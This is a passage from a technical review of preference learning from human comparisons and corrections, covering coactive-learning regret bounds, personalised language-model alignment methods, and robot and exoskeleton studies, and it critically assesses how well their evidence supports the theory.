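|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | Coach | Sleeper |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.6) | Flight | Sleeper |
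| 3 | (0.8, −0.4) | Sleeper | Day train |
| 4 | (0.6, 0) | Sleeper | Day train |
| 5 | (0.4, 0.4) | Day train | Day train |

(In rounds 1 and 3 the top score is a tie.) The total regret, counting the one option on show, is 0.72.

The proof compares two ways of looking at w. Each round adds x̄ − x to it, so after T rounds θ·w equals the sum of all the improvements. Meanwhile w can't grow long quickly. The system chose x because it had the highest score, so w·(x̄ − x) is never positive, and each round adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, where R is the greatest length of a feature vector. The length is therefore at most 2R√T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the improvements sum to at most 2R|θ|√T, and dividing by α gives

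average regret ≤ 2R|θ|/(α√T) + Σξ/(αT).

The system doesn't need to know α. Doubling it halves the bound.

This rule is greedy, but it avoids the traps described earlier because the person supplies the missing information. For example, if the assistant overvalued meals and showed the sleeper, a coactive traveller would reply with the day train and so expose the error. The person now does the exploring, and if they never look beyond what the assistant shows, α is zero and the assistant learns nothing.

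Slack can be negative as well as positive, so better replies can offset occasional bad ones. But once the system shows the best option, no reply can improve on it. If a traveller with β = 5 always compares the day train with the sleeper before replying, they switch to the sleeper 40% of the time and lose an average of 0.032 per round. That slack stays in the bound however long the interaction lasts.

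Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behaviour in real searches provides improvements of this kind. Sixteen undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. For every question, the researchers moved everything the student had clicked during the whole search to the top of the first results page. The reordered page was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%, by a standard measure based on five assessors' relevance ratings. Most of the remaining cases were ties because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Clicks were still reliable when students had unknowingly received pages with the top two results swapped or the top ten reversed. The study supports the claim that clicks usually indicate improvements, but it didn't estimate α, and it measured relevance as judged by the assessors rather than the students' own utility.

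Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no coactive method can make average regret fall faster than 1/√T in general. Their example adds a new feature every round, and faster learning is possible when the number of features, d, is fixed. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) uses the same running sum of corrections but multiplies it by the inverse of a matrix that records which directions earlier corrections covered. If the person always replies with the best option, total regret is of order d log T. The proof uses only the fact that a reply is never worse than the option shown, so replies with no slack give total regret of order (d log T)/α, even if they are never the best.

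Sakaue proves a regret bound for people who sometimes choose a worse option. It grows with the square root of the total utility they lose through their choices. This regret compares the system with what the person actually chose. If a traveller's choices fall short of the best trips by 30 units in total, the bound scales with √30, but regret against the best trips must also include those 30 units.

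### What "more rational" means in each model

| Model | A more rational person has | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Higher β | Long-run regret falls at least as fast as 1/√β |
| Total bias | Smaller C | None while C is below √T; above that, regret falls in proportion to C |
| Several sources | Smaller ω | None while ω is below √(K/M); above that, regret falls in proportion to ω |
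| Learning person | Smaller γ | The exponent of T falls towards ½ |
| Threshold | Smaller ε | The remaining loss falls like ε^(1/3) |
| Coactive | Larger α | Regret falls like 1/α |

A person can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who never wavers but has a false belief about sleepers has a very high β and a large C. Someone with a low β and no bias gives unreliable individual answers, but the assistant can average out the errors. In a short interaction the first person may still be the better source, because a small bias does little harm over ten questions, while noise can easily reverse the ranking.

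Repeating a question gives a designer some evidence about which model fits. If asked twenty times to choose between the day train and the sleeper, a Boltzmann traveller gives mixed answers, while a threshold traveller gives the same answer every time. A traveller who is still learning answers differently after taking a sleeper. Repetition doesn't reveal the effect of the photograph, because the answers look like those of a Boltzmann traveller who slightly prefers sleepers. To detect that effect, the assistant has to change the photograph and ask again.

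## What have tests with people and working systems shown?

Testing a method of this kind requires someone or something to answer its questions. The easiest option is a formula, usually the Boltzmann model with a θ that the researchers have picked. They can then calculate regret exactly, but the method under test normally assumes the same formula. Good results show that the algorithm works when the model is right, but they aren't evidence that people choose this way. A language model playing a character doesn't follow the formula, but it can be much more consistent than a person. Only answers from people can test the assumptions about how people choose, and most studies with human participants are small.

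### Treating every answer as correct

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large study, with 960 participants, of a system called UserAlign. The system looks for the response a person likes best in a fixed pool of 20 answers to a question, such as what to cook for dinner, or 40 generated images. It shows the person the response with the highest estimated utility beside the one that could beat it by the most under any preference vector in the confidence set. It stops when that margin is no more than a threshold ε.

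The theoretical version uses a log-loss confidence set like those of Lee and colleagues. For text responses with 64 features, the formula gives a threshold of about 1,060 after 199 answers. But the length of βθ is at most 3 in this setup, so no vector's log loss can exceed 607 after that many answers, and the set still contains every candidate. In simulations with small ε, this version always reached the cap of 199 questions.

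The practical version also assumes that the person never errs, so it discards every vector that disagrees with any answer. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session on one task, but a boundedly rational traveller would often make mistakes. If the traveller answered the six questions about the four trips once each, the true θ would remain in the set only 21% of the time at β = 5, and 87% at β = 25. When the answers contradict each other, the set shrinks to a single point. No other option then seems able to improve on the current favourite, so UserAlign stops asking, even though the contradiction is evidence that the person makes mistakes.

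With 64 features and 20 responses, such contradictions are rare because some preference vector fits almost any ranking. For the same reason, the system can infer little with certainty about pairs the person hasn't compared. It can be certain of the best response only after each of the other 19 has lost at least once. That takes at least 19 questions, the same number as keeping each winner and replacing the loser. In simulations with GPT-4o-mini playing the person and ε = 0, UserAlign asked an average of 19.1 questions about food and 20.7 about travel. For 40 images it asked 49.3, compared with 39 for keeping each winner.

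The features helped more when the system did not have to reach certainty. With ε = 0.5, UserAlign asked an average of 11.4 questions about food, and its choice beat the language model's default answer every time. The features also helped with a pool of 1,000 responses, where the win rate after 20 questions was 97%, compared with 83% for randomly chosen questions.

In the human study, participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered 10 questions about food or 20 about images. Half played a character from a short description and half followed their own tastes. Each then compared the system's choices with the default response, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often the choice won, after half of the questions and after all of them:

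| Task | Random response | Random questions (half / all) | UserAlign (half / all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, playing a character | 44.2% | 71.7% / 78.3% | 82.5% / 89.2% |
| Food, own tastes | 43.8% | 73.3% / 76.7% | 79.2% / 85.8% |
| Images, playing a character | 46.9% | 75.6% / 81.5% | 81.7% / 90.0% |
| Images, own tastes | 42.3% | 78.3% / 79.2% | 79.8% / 82.4% |

In every row, UserAlign did at least as well after half of its questions as random questioning did after all of its questions. But the evidence is weakest for people following their own tastes, which is the case that matters most. For them, UserAlign's final advantage was 9.1 points for food and 3.2 for images, or about 1.8 and 0.6 standard errors of the difference. For people playing a character, it was about two standard errors in both tasks.

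Beating the default is also easy. Suppose 44% of the responses would beat it for every participant, and participants never erred. A participant who made five comparisons, keeping the winner each time, would see six responses, and the final winner would beat the default 97% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because people err and the share of responses that beat the default varies between them. But the study didn't use this simple rule as a baseline, so it can't show how much of UserAlign's success comes from learning θ.

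### Language models in the person's place

UserAlign can only pick from responses that already exist. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the learned preferences while a language model writes the text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It builds two responses in parallel, choosing each token by its probability under the model plus a learned utility. The second response gets a bonus for uncertainty, which pushes it away from the first, much as CoLSTIM picks a challenger. The person compares the finished responses, and T-POP refits the utility function, a small neural network, without changing the language model. One weakness is that the network learns from finished responses but has to score unfinished ones.

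GPT-4o made every choice according to one of four tastes: creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. For the concise taste, scores from a separate reward model rose sharply over the first 20 comparisons and peaked between 40 and 60. They then levelled off or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. T-POP's average score was 28% higher than that of AMULET, the strongest alternative, on the language model Qwen2-7B and 20% higher on Mistral-7B. The two methods scored almost the same on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.535 and 0.533.

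These tastes can be stated in a word, and how much the comparisons add beyond that depends on the measure of success. Stating the taste in the prompt raised the reward model's average score only from 0.35 to 0.37, while T-POP reached 0.52. But when GPT-4o judged the responses against those of the unmodified model, prompting won 89% of the time and T-POP 94%. GPT-4o was also the simulated user, so T-POP's 94% comes from the same model whose choices it had learned from.

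Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, tried to avoid asking questions whose answers follow from earlier answers. Their method, MPG-DPO, uses an evaluator model that needs little compute to score the two responses in each question for correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. It predicts the other candidate responses' scores from those already collected. Subtracting the rejected response's scores from the chosen response's gives a direction the person likes, and adding such directions together gives more directions the person likes.

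In the trip example, a traveller who picks the sleeper over the coach likes the direction (0.7, −0.6). If the same traveller picks the day train over the sleeper, they also like (−0.2, 0.4). The sum is (0.5, −0.2), the difference between the day train and the coach, so the system doesn't need to query that pair. All the directions that can be inferred this way form a cone. MPG-DPO drops any response that is worse than another according to the cone, then queries the pair on which the remaining preference vectors differ most.

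Like UserAlign, this method mostly takes answers at face value. It rejects an answer only if every remaining vector contradicts it by more than a set margin, so an early mistake can continue to affect the cone. The paper's theorem bounds how often the system asks about responses that the learned cone rules out, but it doesn't guarantee that the cone is right.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters, with the language model Kimi-K3 answering the comparison questions. They gave each method the same number of questions, set by three passes over the training prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, MPG-DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 65.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for APL, an existing method that selects its pairs, and 63.4% for online DPO, which doesn't. MPG-DPO also started from earlier comparisons by Kimi-K3, and it learned more slowly without them.

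To test personalisation, the researchers replaced Kimi-K3 as the judge with each of three other language models. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, MPG-DPO led its best rival by 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points with two of them. With the third it led by 0.1, well within the variation between runs. The three models judge answers differently, but that is not equivalent to three people having different needs. Improving how the five qualities were scored mattered at least as much as choosing the questions. A stronger evaluator raised the win rate on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 56.0% to 58.1%, while the original method had gained only 1.4 points over online DPO.

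### Robots and exoskeletons

Earlier robot studies also put the questions to people, but each involved only a few. In one study by Bıyık and colleagues, 15 people taught a robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a box. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after training with comparisons, and they preferred that way of training, but they didn't find it significantly easier. Several complained about steering the arm by keyboard, and others about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. The comparisons may have helped so much partly because the demonstrations were poor.

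The comparison of information gain with volume removal, described earlier for 15 people and two simulated tasks, also included 12 people working with the real arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule, mixed in random order. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, although on the real arm the two rules didn't differ significantly in how many indistinguishable pairs they produced. In the two simulated tasks, people also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned through information gain. These results support the theory's claim that a good question is one the person can answer confidently. But participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistency, so they may have made fewer errors than ordinary users would.

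Comfort in a powered exoskeleton is hard to measure numerically. *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Novoseller, 2021) describes two sets of trials with the Atalante, a powered exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. In both, the wearer tried a series of gaits, said whether each was better than the one before, and could suggest a change. These suggestions are a form of the coactive feedback described in the previous section.

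The first trials appeared in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), by Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues. Three people each tried 20 gaits while the CoSpar algorithm learned their preferred step length. After five gaits, it had narrowed the range considerably. At the end, each person ranked three gaits without knowing the algorithm's predictions, and all three rankings matched those predictions. The chance of this with random rankings would have been 1 in 216.

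CoSpar's computing time grows exponentially with the number of gait settings and becomes impractical at five. Its successor, LineCoSpar, avoids this growth. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), Tucker, Cheng and colleagues used it to tune six settings, including step length, step height and the tilt of the pelvis. Six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits and gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. Each person then compared the gait that the algorithm rated best with randomly generated gaits four times, without knowing that this was a test. Four people preferred the learned gait every time, one preferred it three times and one preferred it once, making 20 of the 24 comparisons.

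These trials show that the approach can work on real hardware with about 30 tries. They don't show that LineCoSpar beats other methods, because they tested no other method. They also don't show that it found each person's best gait, since a decent gait would usually beat a random one. The suggestions make it hard to tell how much the comparisons contributed, since adding suggestions sped up learning in Novoseller's simulations.

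### Are comparisons too sparse?

In *Preference is More than Comparisons* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Sun and Li argued that comparisons alone give too little information when people answer only a few questions. They let an answer about one pair count as partial evidence about similar pairs. Their system gives each indirect answer a weight between 0 and 1, based on the similarity of the options and the judgement of users or a language model, and a weight of 1 makes it count as much as a direct answer. Weakly related answers can make the estimate less certain. If a pair has only direct answers so far, an indirect answer narrows the confidence interval only if its weight is above about 0.41 after one direct answer, or 0.5 after many.

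Methods that learn θ share information between pairs, because one answer bears on every pair with a similar feature difference. Wang and colleagues argue that this sharing fails when utility isn't a weighted sum of the features. Two of their tests used real rankings, of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 customers and of ten cars by 60 Americans. In 2,000 simulated rounds, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and VACDB had higher regret than two older methods that ignore features and learn about each pair separately. The new methods, which add indirect evidence to those two older ones, did best. Wang and colleagues blame the poor results of MaxInP, CoLSTIM and VACDB mainly on the wrong choice model.

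The simulated answers in this test didn't come from the formula that the losing methods assume, so the test could reveal a failure that most simulations can't. But ten options make only 45 pairs, so 2,000 rounds allow about 44 answers per pair, which makes it easy to learn each pair separately. In another test, with a much larger set of options and only 200 rounds, the feature-based methods beat the two older ones, although the new methods again did well. The sushi and car simulations also combine the preferences of a group. If 60% of customers prefer tuna to squid, the simulated "person" picks tuna 60% of the time, even if each customer always makes the same choice. The tests therefore show that the choice model can fail for a crowd, but they don't show whether it fails for one boundedly rational person.

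### How well do the savings match the theory?

The theory has been better at predicting which questions are useful than how many the system needs. Pădurean and colleagues prove that their theoretical version stops after a number of questions of order ΩK² log(ΩK²), where K is the number of responses and

Ω = S²κ(d + log(1/δ))/ε².

Here S is the limit on the length of βθ, and the formula assumes that ε is larger than the smallest gap between responses. For 20 responses, 64 features, S = 3, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and κ = 4 (its smallest possible value), the formula gives about 60 million questions. The practical version used 11 questions. The rougher rule from the section on regret, d²/β², gives about 455 questions for 64 features and β = 3. The small numbers in practice are consistent with these bounds, because the bounds are for finding a nearly optimal response in the worst case, while the tests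 only required a response better than the default.

Choosing questions well cut the number needed by about half in the UserAlign study. The benefit was much smaller in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where APL scored within 0.7 points of online DPO on every measure. That study compared results after equal numbers of questions, so it doesn't show how many questions a better rule for choosing them would save.

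Demonstrations saved more comparisons. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. This fits their proof that demonstrations should come before comparisons, but the simulated demonstrations were close to optimal. Learning on the arm task was slower with three demonstrations than with one, apparently because good demonstrations were harder to produce for that task.

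None of the human studies can show how the number of questions needed grows with the number of features or falls as β rises. The exoskeleton trials used 20 gaits for one setting and 30 for six settings, but the researchers fixed those numbers in advance.

### Did any study measure or vary β?

| Study | Who answered | Number of questions | Consistency of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pădurean and colleagues | 960 people | 10 or 20 | Perfect, by assumption |
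| Qu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Best scores after 40–60 | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kimi-K3 and other language models | Three passes over the prompts | Unknown |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 people in simulated tasks, 12 with a robot arm | 15 per rule | Fixed in the model, not fitted to each person |
| Novoseller | Three people, then six | 20 or 30 gaits | Varied only in simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulations, some from real rankings | 200 or 2,000 | Partly disagreement within a group |

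None of these studies estimated β for their participants. The seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues did, but it used stated goals rather than the participants' own tastes. The web-search study of coactive learning measured whether clicks pointed to better results. Novoseller varied the noise in simulated answers and found that LineCoSpar handled moderate noise but did worse with more.

In the exoskeleton trials, people chose the learned gait in 20 of 24 comparisons. If the learned gait really was better every time, those 5 to 1 odds suggest that β times the typical utility gap was roughly 1.6. The trials can't separate β from the gap. For the one person who chose the learned gait only once, the estimate of their preferences may have been wrong, rather than their β being low.

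The UserAlign study is harder to interpret because each participant's final verdict is also a noisy comparison. A win rate of 86% could mean that the system chose badly for one person in seven, or that it chose well and some people misjudged the result. Win rates were higher when people played a character than when they followed their own tastes. People playing a character may have answered more consistently, or the character's tastes may have been easier to describe with the 64 text features or the 512 image features.
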